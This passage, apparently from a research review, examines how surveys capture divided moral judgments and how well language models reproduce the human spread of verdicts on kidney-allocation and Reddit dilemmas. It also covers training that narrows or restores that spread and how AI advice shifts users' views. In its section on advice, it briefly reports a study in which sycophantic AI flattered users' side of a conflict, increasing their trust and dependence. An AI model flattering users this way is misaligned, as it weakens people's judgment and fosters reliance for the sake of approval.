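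The models make the same prediction for the divided kidney case. Suppose that someone counts a year of life as 1 point, a dependent as 5 and a year of waiting as 2, and ignores the rest. Patient A then scores 10 + 5 + 10 = 25 and patient B scores 20 + 0 + 6 = 26. The scores are close, both are fairly high, and each patient is ahead on something. A coin flip on this case wouldn't reveal which model is right, so researchers need cases on which the models part:

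| Model | Divided kidney case | Two strong candidates who differ only by one drink a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference | Coin | Coin |
| Desirability (both strong) | Coin | Coin |
| Conflict | Coin | Choose the lighter drinker |

Most people flipped the coin in the drinks case, which counts against the conflict model, at least as an account of every flip. (The table assumes that the person in the conflict model accepts any lead, however small.)

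To compare the models, McElfresh and colleagues gave each participant 40 random pairs of patients, fitted the models to half of each person's answers, and tested them on the other half. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the difference model fit best for 29. A desirability model in which people flip when both patients are strong candidates fit best for 22, and the version for two weak candidates fit best for 8. The conflict model fit best for nobody. An ordinary neural network, whose fit doesn't explain people's choices, fit best for 30.

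I wouldn't read much into the exact counts, since each model had only 20 answers to learn from and the leading ones were almost equally accurate. Eleven people were best described by a model in which they flip when the patients are very different, which makes little sense as a way to choose and may just reflect overfitting. The conflict model was also strict, because one of two randomly chosen patients is seldom ahead on everything. It is safer to conclude that people flip for different reasons, so a single "undecided" category mixes those reasons together.

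A survey could separate people's reasons for choosing the third option by varying its wording. Dickerson and colleagues tried "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney" and "both patients are too similar" on language models, and a survey could use the same wordings with people.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, instead distinguish conflict from indifference. They model a person as having several priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting family, that don't reduce to one score. A person is in *conflict* when strong priorities favor opposite options, as when choosing between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers. A person is *indifferent* when no priority gives much reason to prefer either option, as when choosing between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag. Both might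 flip a coin, but only the person in conflict would be troubled by the choice.

They also simulated what happens to a model when undecided people have to choose. The simulated people chose at random, went by the feature most important to them, or favored whoever was most like themselves. In every version, the model learned the wrong weights, with an error 14% to 24% as large as the maximum possible. Its choices were still nearly as good as the right ones on average, but in the worst single case it lost 17% to 39% of what was at stake.

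Letting the simulated people say "undecided" made learning much faster. With moderate indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a standard forced-choice model and 0.34 for a model that discarded the undecided answers. An "undecided" answer narrows down the weights considerably because it places the person near a tie. Having people also say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference. The gain may be smaller with real people, because Flanigan and Si assume that everyone reports indecision accurately, and some survey respondents would choose "undecided" to avoid thinking.

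They also describe how thoughtful people can look unstable. Someone may care more about the pattern of decisions than about any single one, and want the hospital to give some kidneys to those who gain most and some to those who have waited longest. That person can't express this view by choosing between A and B, so they may deliberately pick A one day and B the next. Boerstler and colleagues' measure would count this as instability.

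### Asking for reasons

The 20 interviews by Keswani and colleagues are rare evidence of the thinking behind verdicts on a case like the divided one. One pair shown to every interviewee came from Boerstler and colleagues' study. Patient A was underweight, had a dependent and would gain 10 years, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. Twelve people chose A and eight chose B.

In a survey, that would be another close split. In the interviews, one person called the choice "really difficult" and, "in a spot of indecisiveness", decided by years of life. Another thought that the positives and negatives cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longest. A third chose A because of the dependent and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A dataset would record all three verdicts as plain votes for A or B. A fourth person, though, had a fixed order of priorities,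 with years of life first and dependents considered only if the years were close.

Interviews can also record a change of mind as it happens. One person had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Because the person gave the reason for the change, it looks like reflection, but it would look like noise in a record of choices alone.

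Explanations can also help find mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. They then reviewed their own and each other's explanations and rejected those that made no sense. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators checked their own work and to 0.69 after they checked everybody's, though some real differences remained.

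The self-check would work well for moral verdicts, since someone who reads their own explanation a week later and no longer recognizes it probably misread the case. The peer check is riskier. A colleague may reject an explanation because they hold a different moral view, and the researcher would then delete that disagreement as an error.

People may make up their reasons after choosing, and asking for reasons may change the verdict. Interviews are also too slow to conduct for 1.7 million judgments.

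With enough repeated answers, statistics can partly separate these cases without asking people to explain their verdicts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a framework that splits the variation in people's labels into parts due to the difficulty of the item, each annotator's stable tendencies, and how particular annotators agree or disagree with each other. In its case study, most of the disagreement came from stable tendencies rather than ambiguous items. Such a method could show a developer that a group's split is systematic, but not why one person weighs dependents more than another.

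### What remains open with perfect data

A researcher could combine all of these methods. Participants would see the divided case several times, with the option of flipping a coin, and explain their answers. The study might find that 40% of people firmly favor patient A, 35% firmly favor patient B and 25% are undecided (the numbers are invented). That would describe public opinion much better than "52.9% to 47.1%", and a developer could print it unchanged.

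It still wouldn't show whether there is a fact about who should get the kidney. The coin seems the most promising evidence, because it lets people decline to rank the patients. But a person may flip it because they think neither patient is the better candidate, because they think one is but can't tell which, or because they don't want to be responsible for somebody's death. Only the first reason is an opinion about whether there is a fact, and that opinion could be wrong.

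Instability in one person's verdicts is no better as evidence, because the record looks the same whether or not the person made a mistake. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if a person judges the same act right one week and wrong the next, at least one of the verdicts is mistaken. But if it is indeterminate which patient should get the kidney, someone who picks A on Monday and B on Thursday may have made no mistake. To know whether changing verdicts is a mistake, we would first have to know whether the question has an answer.

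To get around this by calibration, a developer would need a list of moral questions known to have no determinate answer. The developer could then measure how often people flip the coin on those questions and use that rate for comparison. But epistemicists think there are no such questions, and people who think there are some disagree about which ones.

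## How well language models reproduce divided judgment

Language models mostly give the same moral verdicts as people when people agree. When people divide, the models tend to settle on one answer and repeat it. This failure comes partly from training and partly from how researchers ask the question.

### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) measures distributional alignment, or how closely a model's answers match the spread of a population's answers. It uses 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that also supplied *SCRUPLES*. In one, the poster's brother wants help paying for graduate school. The poster can afford it but has two children, and asks whether it's okay not to pay. The dataset has 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma, each with a written reason.

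Models train on a lot of Reddit text, so a model might repeat a memorized verdict instead of judging the case. To guard against this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language. They then asked it three times whether the retelling still looked like a post from the forum, and dropped every dilemma it flagged even once. Only 7.2% of the dilemmas remained, so they are probably not typical of the forum.

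The researchers put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human verdicts, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that called the action acceptable. If 17 of 32 people call an action acceptable (53%) and the model does so 31 times out of 32 (97%), the gap is 0.44, where 0 is a perfect match.

Across all the dilemmas, the gap averaged 0.25 for the best single models (GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini), 0.28 for the Claude models and 0.22 for a panel that pooled the answers of ten models from six families. Asking a model to answer as a forum member of a given age and gender did no better than plain prompting. The models' judgments were close to people's where more than 90% of people agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models, which often gave one verdict almost every time. Russo, Röttger and colleagues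 (2025) reported in the July 2025 version of the same paper that this verdict was usually "acceptable".

To judge these numbers, it helps to know what a predictor could score without reading the dilemmas at all. The 2025 version describes the bands of agreement as almost equal in size, which makes a rough calculation possible:

| | 50–60% of people agree | 90–100% of people agree | All dilemmas |
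| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answering "50%" | about 0.05 | about 0.45 | about 0.25 |
| Always giving the majority's verdict | about 0.45 | about 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| GPT models | about 0.34 | low | 0.25 |
| Panel of ten models | about 0.30 | low | 0.22 |

A program that output "50%" for every dilemma would match the best single models overall and easily beat them on the divided cases. It would be useless, though, because it would also output 50% for the clearest cases. The average gap alone therefore can't show whether a model can distinguish divided cases from clear ones.

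### What the two labels leave out

The dataset keeps only two of the forum's five labels, "the author is wrong" and "the other person is wrong". The researchers report that these two make up 98.6% of comments. In the older *SCRUPLES* data, they made up about 84%.

Leaving out responses that ask for more information matters most on split cases. If 12 people blame the author, 12 blame the other person and 8 ask for more information, the dataset records an even split among 24 people and omits the quarter who declined to judge. A model that answered "it depends what was agreed beforehand" could not match those 8 people because the dataset doesn't include their responses.

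The two versions of the paper also differ on which verdict was more common. In the 2025 version, 63% of comments clear the poster and 27% blame them, while the published version reverses these figures. The 2025 order fits the *SCRUPLES* data better, but the discrepancy makes it hard to say whether the models' tendency to answer "acceptable" reflects the forum's leaning.

### Borrowing people's values

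Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons that people and models gave into 60 moral values. The models' ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common accounted for 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

This suggested a remedy, which they call Dynamic Moral Profiling:

1. Count how often people mention each of the 60 values across the whole dataset.
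2. For each topic, such as family or work, estimate a distribution of values that starts from the overall counts and shifts towards what people mention on that topic. A Dirichlet distribution controls how far it may shift.
3. For each answer needed, draw a small set of values with weights from the topic's distribution.
4. Ask the model to judge the dilemma in the light of those values, and count the verdicts.

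For the graduate school dilemma, one draw might stress autonomy and child welfare, and the model would probably say that the author may refuse. Another might stress compassion and family harmony and lead to the opposite verdict. The values don't show how people voted. On a clear-cut dilemma, most values presumably support the same verdict, so the model's verdicts still agree.

The average gap fell from 22 percentage points for the panel to 8, which the researchers report as a 64.3% improvement. Giving the same answer to every dilemma could not achieve that, so the method must detect real differences between dilemmas. On 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11.

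The fall from 31 points to 5 on the most divided dilemmas is harder to interpret. A predictor that always output "50%" would also score about 5. A model that tossed a fair coin for each of 32 answers would miss the human share by about 8 points on average, through chance alone. A gap of 5 is smaller than independent answers should produce, so somebody should replicate the result.

Users see one reply rather than 32, so the researchers merged several sampled replies into a single answer that covers a range of views. They asked 100 people to compare it with an ordinary answer. People rated the merged answer as more pluralistic and about as clear and useful, but they preferred it only 51.6% of the time.

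### Kidney choices

Dickerson and colleagues gave the kidney survey of McElfresh and colleagues to nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since been released.

Over 14 choices, 17.3% of human answers went to the less popular patient. For the eight models with published figures, the share ranged from 0.2% for Llama (two answers out of 840) to 6.2% for Claude. The paper seems to determine which patient is "less popular" separately for people and for each model. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, while most people did not. Doing so on just one of the 14 choices would put more than 6.2% of its answers in the human minority. The percentages therefore show how little each model's answers vary, not how often the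 model agrees with people.

A second experiment, which compared every pair of eight patient types differing in age, drinking and health, suggests why. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People usually put age first, but might still pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. A model that decides by one feature has no close calls, so its answers don't vary.

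Dickerson and colleagues also used the cases that Boerstler and colleagues had chosen to divide people. On these cases, the models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours, and less to waiting time and body weight. In the divided kidney case, this weighting would favor patient B, who would gain more years of life and works more hours. A model could therefore assign a probability near 100% to choosing patient B, whom 47.1% of answers favored.

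The models rarely chose the coin flip when the survey offered it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but far less often than people did. Rewording the option as "I need more information" hardly changed the overall result.

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, 30 from each, and tested them on ten further decisions per person. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy when people had to choose and from 45% to 66% when they could flip a coin. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about as well (78% and 64%). The fine-tuned models began flipping coins, but over 60% of their flips were on decisions where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the flips that people made.

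Dickerson and colleagues read this as a failure to learn when indecision is appropriate, but the figures may partly measure how unpredictable individuals are. The test compares each answer with one person's decision, and the prompt gives the model no information about that person. If everybody flipped a coin on a random 30% of cases, a model that also flipped 30% of the time would still put 70% of its flips on the wrong cases and miss 70% of people's flips. The reported figures are close to that. Researchers would need several people's answers to each pair to separate individual unpredictability from a failure to learn.

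### The same verdict for different reasons

Matching verdicts can hide differences too. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) collected new verdicts and reasons from people and models for 500 items from the ETHICS benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% to 89% of items, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

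One item asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth. The driver's excuse is "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected it, but two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties and excuses, people's most common classification was "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the three leading models' was "morally wrong" (57.0%).

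This matters for a predictor because a different reason can lead to a different verdict in another case. If the driver said "No because I painted this car", people would presumably still call the excuse irrelevant. A model that rejects excuses only when it finds wrongdoing in them might accept this one.

The reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. People also differ in the reasons they choose. On everyday moral questions, annotators could pick several principles from a list of ten, and the researchers scored the overlap between two selections from 0 to 1. Two people averaged 0.42, a person and a model 0.35, and two of the leading models 0.69. The models therefore overlapped with people only somewhat less than people did with each other, but much more with one another. The five annotators had a broadly Central European background,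 so a wider sample might overlap even less.

### Should a model's repeated answers stand for a population?

Both the Reddit and the kidney studies compare one model's repeated answers to the same question with the answers of many people. This can seem unfair, because a model's repeated answers are more like one person's answers over many sessions, which were fairly consistent even on the kidney case that divided people.

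Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are studying how a deployed system behaves, not treating the model as a population. They add that, in practice, many users put similar questions to the same model. This is a good point about a system that gives verdicts, since one model's habit could replace many committees that would have disagreed. But the comparison doesn't show what the model has learned about people.

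In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 727 Americans rate the morality of 144 short scenarios from −4 to 4, then questioned GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3-32B in several ways. In one, they asked for a single rating 500 times and treated the results as a population. In others, they asked directly what share of people would choose each rating, or what the average and standard deviation of people's ratings would be.

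Repeated answers were among the poorest matches to the human ratings, and the direct questions generally did better. The best wording depended on the model. Asking for shares worked well for GPT-5 but badly for Qwen, which gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Qwen did better when asked for an average and a standard deviation.

GPT-5 could also partly predict which scenarios divide people. Its estimates of the standard deviation had a correlation of 0.53 with the real figures, compared with 0.32 for GPT-3.5. GPT-5's estimates therefore account for only about 28% of the variance in how divisive the scenarios are.

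A model's stated confidence is a poor measure of model uncertainty. GPT-5 reported lower confidence in its ratings on scenarios where people disagreed more, but its confidence had almost no relation to how far its ratings were from the human average (a correlation of −0.02).

The same study included a survey on family and gender roles from 32 countries. GPT-4.1's predictions of average answers were among the closest for the United States and the furthest off for Japan, so a model may predict the split in one population accurately but do poorly on another.

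### Models trained on checkable answers

Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how this training affects predictions of human disagreement. They compared five reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with five chat models built on the same underlying models, in sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The five tasks were spotting hate speech, choosing the better chatbot reply and identifying three kinds of emotion in online posts. None involved moral dilemmas, though judging hate speech is similar.

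The most relevant test used only items where between a third and a half of annotators held the minority view. The models had to state what percentage of annotators would say yes. Averaged over the five tasks and the model sizes, with no examples in the prompt, the gaps were:

| Predictor | Average gap |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat model, answering at once | 0.26 |
| Ordinary chat model, after reasoning step by step | 0.21 |
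| Reasoning model | 0.25 |
| Always answering "50%" | at most 0.17 |

The reasoning models did clearly worse than ordinary models that reasoned step by step, and about as well as ordinary models that answered at once. With examples in the prompt, they were the worst of the three (0.26 against 0.24 for both others). Forcing some of them to think for longer brought no reliable improvement. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since it helped the ordinary models. Ni and colleagues suspect the training, because it rewards a model for arriving at one correct answer, but they did not test this. The cause is also harder to isolate because most of the reasoning models were smaller ones trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

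Guessing 50% every time beats the models here only because the researchers selected the divided items in advance, but the result still shows how little the models gained from reading those items. A small classifier trained on thousands of human labels averaged about 0.16, so even training directly on people's disagreements barely improved on the constant guess.

In 92.5% of 120 comparisons on randomly chosen items, stated percentages again came closer to the annotators' split than repeated answers did. Repeated answers were better at identifying the majority's label, so a developer who chooses a method on that basis may choose the worse one for predicting a split.

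### Why training narrows the answers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in text by many writers. The penalty is log loss, so pretraining rewards the model for reproducing disagreement among those writers.

Later training turns the model into an assistant, and much of it works by maximising a reward. Suppose the reward for a verdict on the divided kidney case is the share of raters who like it, 0.53 for patient A and 0.47 for patient B. The average reward, like accuracy, is then highest when the model always answers "patient A", however small A's lead. *GFlowRL* (2026) describes a general tendency of reward maximisation to concentrate on the single highest-reward answer. In experiments at Meta, *MaD-RL* (2026) found that a standard form of reinforcement learning narrowed the range of a model's outputs. Developers often add a penalty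 for moving too far from the starting model, which slows this narrowing.

One alternative is to train the model to give each answer with a probability that grows with its reward r, in proportion to e^(βr). The number β sets how sharply the model favors better answers. For the two kidney verdicts:

| β | How often the model answers "patient A" |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 53% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 99.8% |

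This kind of training keeps some variety in the model's verdicts, but it reproduces the human split at only one setting, so someone has to tune it to match people.

Some of the disagreement is lost even earlier, because the reward often comes from a separate model trained to predict human ratings. If that model gives each answer a single score, it has already averaged the raters' judgments. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that learn the full distribution of ratings instead. On chatbot replies rated by several people, their predictions more often had multiple peaks when the raters were polarised.

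*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared models from three families (Gemma, Qwen and Llama) before and after assistant training, using seven datasets that included opinion surveys, book preferences and random draws from an urn. In 20 of the 21 comparisons, the assistant version was further from the target distribution than the pretrained version. On a survey of global opinion, Gemma's divergence from the target rose from 0.094 to 0.270, where 0 means identical. The researchers attribute most of this to answers concentrating on a single option.

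The pattern also appears outside these tasks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2024 study by Takemoto that tested models on scenarios from the Moral Machine, a large experiment on unavoidable self-driving car collisions. The models' preferences were almost fixed, while people's varied by degree.

### Training that restores the spread

Spectrum Tuning starts again from the pretrained model. Each training example describes a source, such as an urn of colored balls or a person filling in a survey, and then lists many answers from that source in random order. Only the answers count towards the penalty. To minimize it, the model has to start with probabilities that match how answers from such sources are usually spread, and it can adjust them after each answer.

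Sorensen and colleagues assembled training data from more than 40 sources and tested the tuned models on the seven datasets, all of which were excluded from training. The tuned models matched the target distribution better than the pretrained models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. Gemma's divergence on the global survey fell to 0.077. At general tasks, the tuned models are worse than the assistant versions and about as good as the pretrained ones. A developer could accept this weaker performance in a separate predictor, though probably not in a chatbot.

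Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) studied a narrower problem in *Sample What You Say*. A model can state a distribution correctly and still fail to draw answers from it. When they told a small Qwen model that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

Their remedy rewards each answer according to how rare it is compared with the target. Suppose the target is 53% for patient A and the model answers 64 times, with 60 answers for A and 4 for B. For each answer, the reward is twice the difference between the target share and that verdict's share of the other 63 answers:

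- An answer of "patient A" earns 2 × (0.53 − 59/63), or about −0.81.
- An answer of "patient B" earns 2 × (0.47 − 3/63), or about +0.84.

Training then makes "patient B" more likely until the shares are close to the target. Giving the whole group one score fails because the training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Every answer would end up with a reward of zero, and the model would learn nothing.

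On prompts that stated how a country's people had answered an opinion question, this removed at least 80% of the error not due to chance. It also removed 61% to 72% of this error on book preferences, a task the model had not trained on. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 2.1 points.

This method suits a system that gives each user one verdict and should match a known split across many users. It can't replace a survey, because the main version of the training gives the model the split. When Arabi and colleagues removed the stated percentages and left clues such as the respondents' country, the trained model made 56% to 69% less error than before training, so it could rely partly on what it had already learned. Neither study tested its method on moral dilemmas, so a developer would first have to try the method on cases with a known split, such as the divided kidney case.

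## Which output helps someone who has to act

Even if a model predicts the 53–47 split perfectly, someone still has to decide what to do. That person might be a doctor who wants advice and can ignore it, or a hospital administrator who needs a rule for allocating one kidney. Psychologists have run many experiments on how advice affects people, but choosing a rule depends mostly on argument.

### One verdict moves people who don't notice it

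Later work builds on an experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each participant one of these answers and asked for a verdict on one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, you can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, you can push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley.

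Participants leaned towards whichever answer they had read. In the bridge version, the advice changed which verdict the majority gave. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference, and 80% said they would have given the same verdict without the advice. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, so it may overstate the effect on people who read less carefully.

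Krügel and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should decline to take a moral stance, and ideally give arguments on both sides with a caveat. They didn't test either response, and they warn that a chatbot may not recognize everyday dilemmas.

The chatbot's influence would be less worrying if people were weighing its arguments. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this with 663 people in the UK. In one dilemma, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then learn that you could get $300 online. An AI advisor recommended the selfish option and gave sensible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

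Advice without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with sensible reasons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way. So people check advice for obvious nonsense, but good reasons added little or nothing to a bare recommendation. *Justification optional*, a later experiment by Krügel's team with 1,269 participants, also found that people accepted advice no more readily when it came with an argument. A developer who attaches an explanation to "patient A should get the kidney" therefore can't assume that users will weigh the explanation.

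The evidence on how long chatbots' influence on moral views lasts is mixed. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from consequences. Each of 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of them, and their own leanings moved towards their chatbot's theory. Two weeks later, the gap between the two groups had narrowed from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations in rule-based leaning and from 0.98 to 0.73 in consequence-based leaning. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have repeated remembered answers. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people's ratings shifted after they talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and the shift was larger two weeks later. A neutral chatbot caused no change.

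On the other hand, the military field study *Robots in the moral loop* found that people often moved back towards their initial preferences when they received alternative input, which is some reason to give users a second view. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It gave participants advice from an AI and a human at once. They mostly followed the advice when the two agreed, but when the two conflicted, they went by its content and how helpful it seemed rather than who gave it. This suggests that opposing recommendations make people look at the content, though it doesn't show that they judge any better.

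Asking users which output they like won't settle which one helps them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people whose AI flattered their side of a personal conflict became less willing to repair it, but they trusted that AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

### Vote shares move people too

A verdict distribution has an effect even though it contains no recommendation. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge two dilemmas each from the Reddit forum that supplied *SCRUPLES*. People gave a verdict and a confidence rating, saw a display about how Reddit users had judged the case, and answered again. A control group did an unrelated task instead.

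| Display | Switched verdict or became less confident | Kept verdict and became more confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Share of verdicts on each side | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of each side that sounded certain | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

(The last column leaves out people who were already as confident as the scale allowed.)

Seeing the shares moved people towards the majority. Among people who saw only the shares, 27.3% of those in the minority switched or lost confidence, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. Still, nearly three quarters of the minority did neither, so most people don't simply treat the larger number as the answer.

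In the statistical model that Chen and colleagues fitted, a near-even split unsettles both sides almost equally, while a lopsided one mostly affects the minority. Someone who chose patient B in the divided kidney case and learned that 52.9% disagreed would have about 1.3 times the odds of weakening as someone who chose A and learned that 47.1% disagreed. If the split were 80 to 20, the ratio would be about 15. One participant wrote that a nearly even split "leaves me a little uncertain either way", which seems sensible.

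The certainty display had a different effect. When people saw both kinds of information, confidence on their own side was still associated with keeping their judgment, but confidence on the other side no longer had a clear effect. Chen and colleagues point out that this could protect either a well-founded minority view or a mistaken one. Their experiment can't show which happened, because the dilemmas have no established correct answers, and it measured only immediate responses.

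### The comparison that is missing

No experiment appears to have compared the four outputs directly. Chen and colleagues did not compare vote shares with reasons, and the advice experiments mostly compare one recommendation with another.

A direct test could use the divided kidney case, the near-unanimous one and a case that splits people about 70 to 30. Participants would give a verdict, with "neither" as an option, and then see one of these at random:

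- nothing about the case (the control group)
- "Patient A should get the kidney", or the same sentence with patient B
- the vote shares
- the main reasons on each side, without numbers
- "No verdict. Please refer this case to a person."
- "Neither patient is determinately the better candidate", with the weighing that leaves the matter open

They would then answer again, and once more two weeks later. If the advice named patient B for half of the second group, researchers could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the case.

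This experiment couldn't show whether people changed their judgments in the right direction either. It could instead test whether they can state the best reason for choosing the other patient, whether they know that people disagree, and whether they notice how much the output changed their judgment. Detecting a difference as small as 15.9% versus 12.1% would take about 1,300 judgments per group, or roughly 7,800 in all. That is a large study but not an unusual one, since Chen and colleagues collected 4,318.

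Until someone tests this, giving reasons on both sides looks like the best choice for a person seeking advice, but the evidence for it is indirect. The predictor could then show the vote shares, labeled as a count of people. Asking users for their own verdict first is worthwhile because it records what they thought before they saw the output, although participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment did this and many still shifted their verdicts.

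### One hundred kidneys

In the divided case, a hospital still has to choose which patient gets the kidney. Suppose that over several years it sees 100 pairs of patients like A and B, with one kidney available for each pair. It could follow the majority every time, hold a lottery weighted by the vote shares, flip a fair coin, or refer each case to a different doctor. Assume that the doctors are split in the same proportions as the survey answers.

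| Rule | Kidneys for the patient A's | Kidneys for the patient B's | Chance that an outcome matches a random survey answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority rule | 100 | 0 | 52.9% |
| Weighted lottery | About 53 | About 47 | 50.2% |
| Even coin flip | About 50 | About 50 | 50.0% |
| Referral to a doctor | About 53 | About 47 | 50.2% |

Chance would move the figures in the last three rows by about 10 kidneys either way.

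The case for a lottery is strong here because it gives the minority's view proportionate influence and lowers overall agreement with the public by less than 3 points. The loss is largest when people divide 75 to 25, where majority rule matches 75% of answers and the weighted lottery matches only 62.5%. When people are nearly unanimous, the two rules give almost the same results.

A lottery is also less sensitive to survey error. The 52.9% has a margin of error of about 11 points. If the true share for patient A were 47%, a hospital following the survey's majority would send all 100 kidneys to the less popular patient. A lottery using the wrong figure would send only about six kidneys to a different patient than one using the correct figure.

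A lottery weighted by votes gives patients different chances because of what strangers think of them, so a prejudice influences the outcome in proportion to how many people share it. In the earlier example, where 90% of people approve of refusing to rent to Roma families, the lottery would allow the refusal 90 times in 100. An even coin flip ignores the votes and gives both patients the same chance. That makes sense if their claims are equal or can't be ranked, but it would be absurd in the near-unanimous case, so somebody has to decide when to use the coin.

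Majority rule has the advantage of treating like cases alike. Every patient B gets the same answer for the same reason, and the hospital can publish that answer in advance. Under a lottery, one patient B may get a kidney in March while an identical patient in April does not. A defender of the lottery can say that both had the same chance, which is what equal treatment requires when there aren't enough kidneys. The patient in April may find that hard to accept, but under majority rule no patient B has any chance of a kidney.

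The results of referral depend on who decides, so it is not really a rival to the other rules. A standing committee with settled views might allocate all 100 kidneys the same way. Referral adds someone who has to answer for the decision, but the advice experiments suggest that a doctor who first reads "patient A should get the kidney" may endorse the model's verdict and believe it is their own. A hospital that wants an independent judgment should have doctors record theirs before they see any output.

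### Which kind of split is it?

These rules divide influence among people who hold different verdicts, so they work best when the disagreement is firm. In the kidney study, roughly two fifths of the split came from people changing their own answers. People who would have reversed their verdict the next day suffer no lasting defeat when a hospital overrules it, so 47.1% overstates how many people are on the losing side. If the split came mostly from people who would choose a coin flip in a survey that offered one, flipping a fair coin would give them what they want.

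The split could also come from doubt about which moral theory is correct. In that case a hospital might try to weigh the theories instead of the people. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness is one method for doing so. "Choiceworthiness" is how strongly a theory supports an option. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built a system that uses the method, which they take from the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. In its simplest form, the score of an option *a* is

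EC(a) = Σ C(T) × CW_T(a)

C(T) is the probability that theory T is correct, and CW_T(a) is the choiceworthiness of *a* according to T. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Probability | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only years of life gained matter | 40% | 10 | 20 |
| Dependents and waiting time matter most | 60% | 16 | 12 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 13.6 | 15.2 |

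Patient B gets the kidney even though the more probable theory favors patient A, because the gap between the patients is 10 points under the less probable theory and only 4 under the more probable one. A majority vote between theories would ignore the size of these gaps.

The example assumes that a point means the same thing in both theories, which is hard to justify. Takeshita and colleagues divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation so that no theory dominates merely because it uses larger numbers. They calculate the standard deviation over the options under consideration, since it is difficult to choose a more representative set. But with only two options, this makes the gap between them the same size in every theory. Patient A then scores 5.6 and patient B scores 5.2, which reverses the decision. With two patients, this version of the method always picks the one favored by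 the theories with more combined probability, regardless of how much is at stake.

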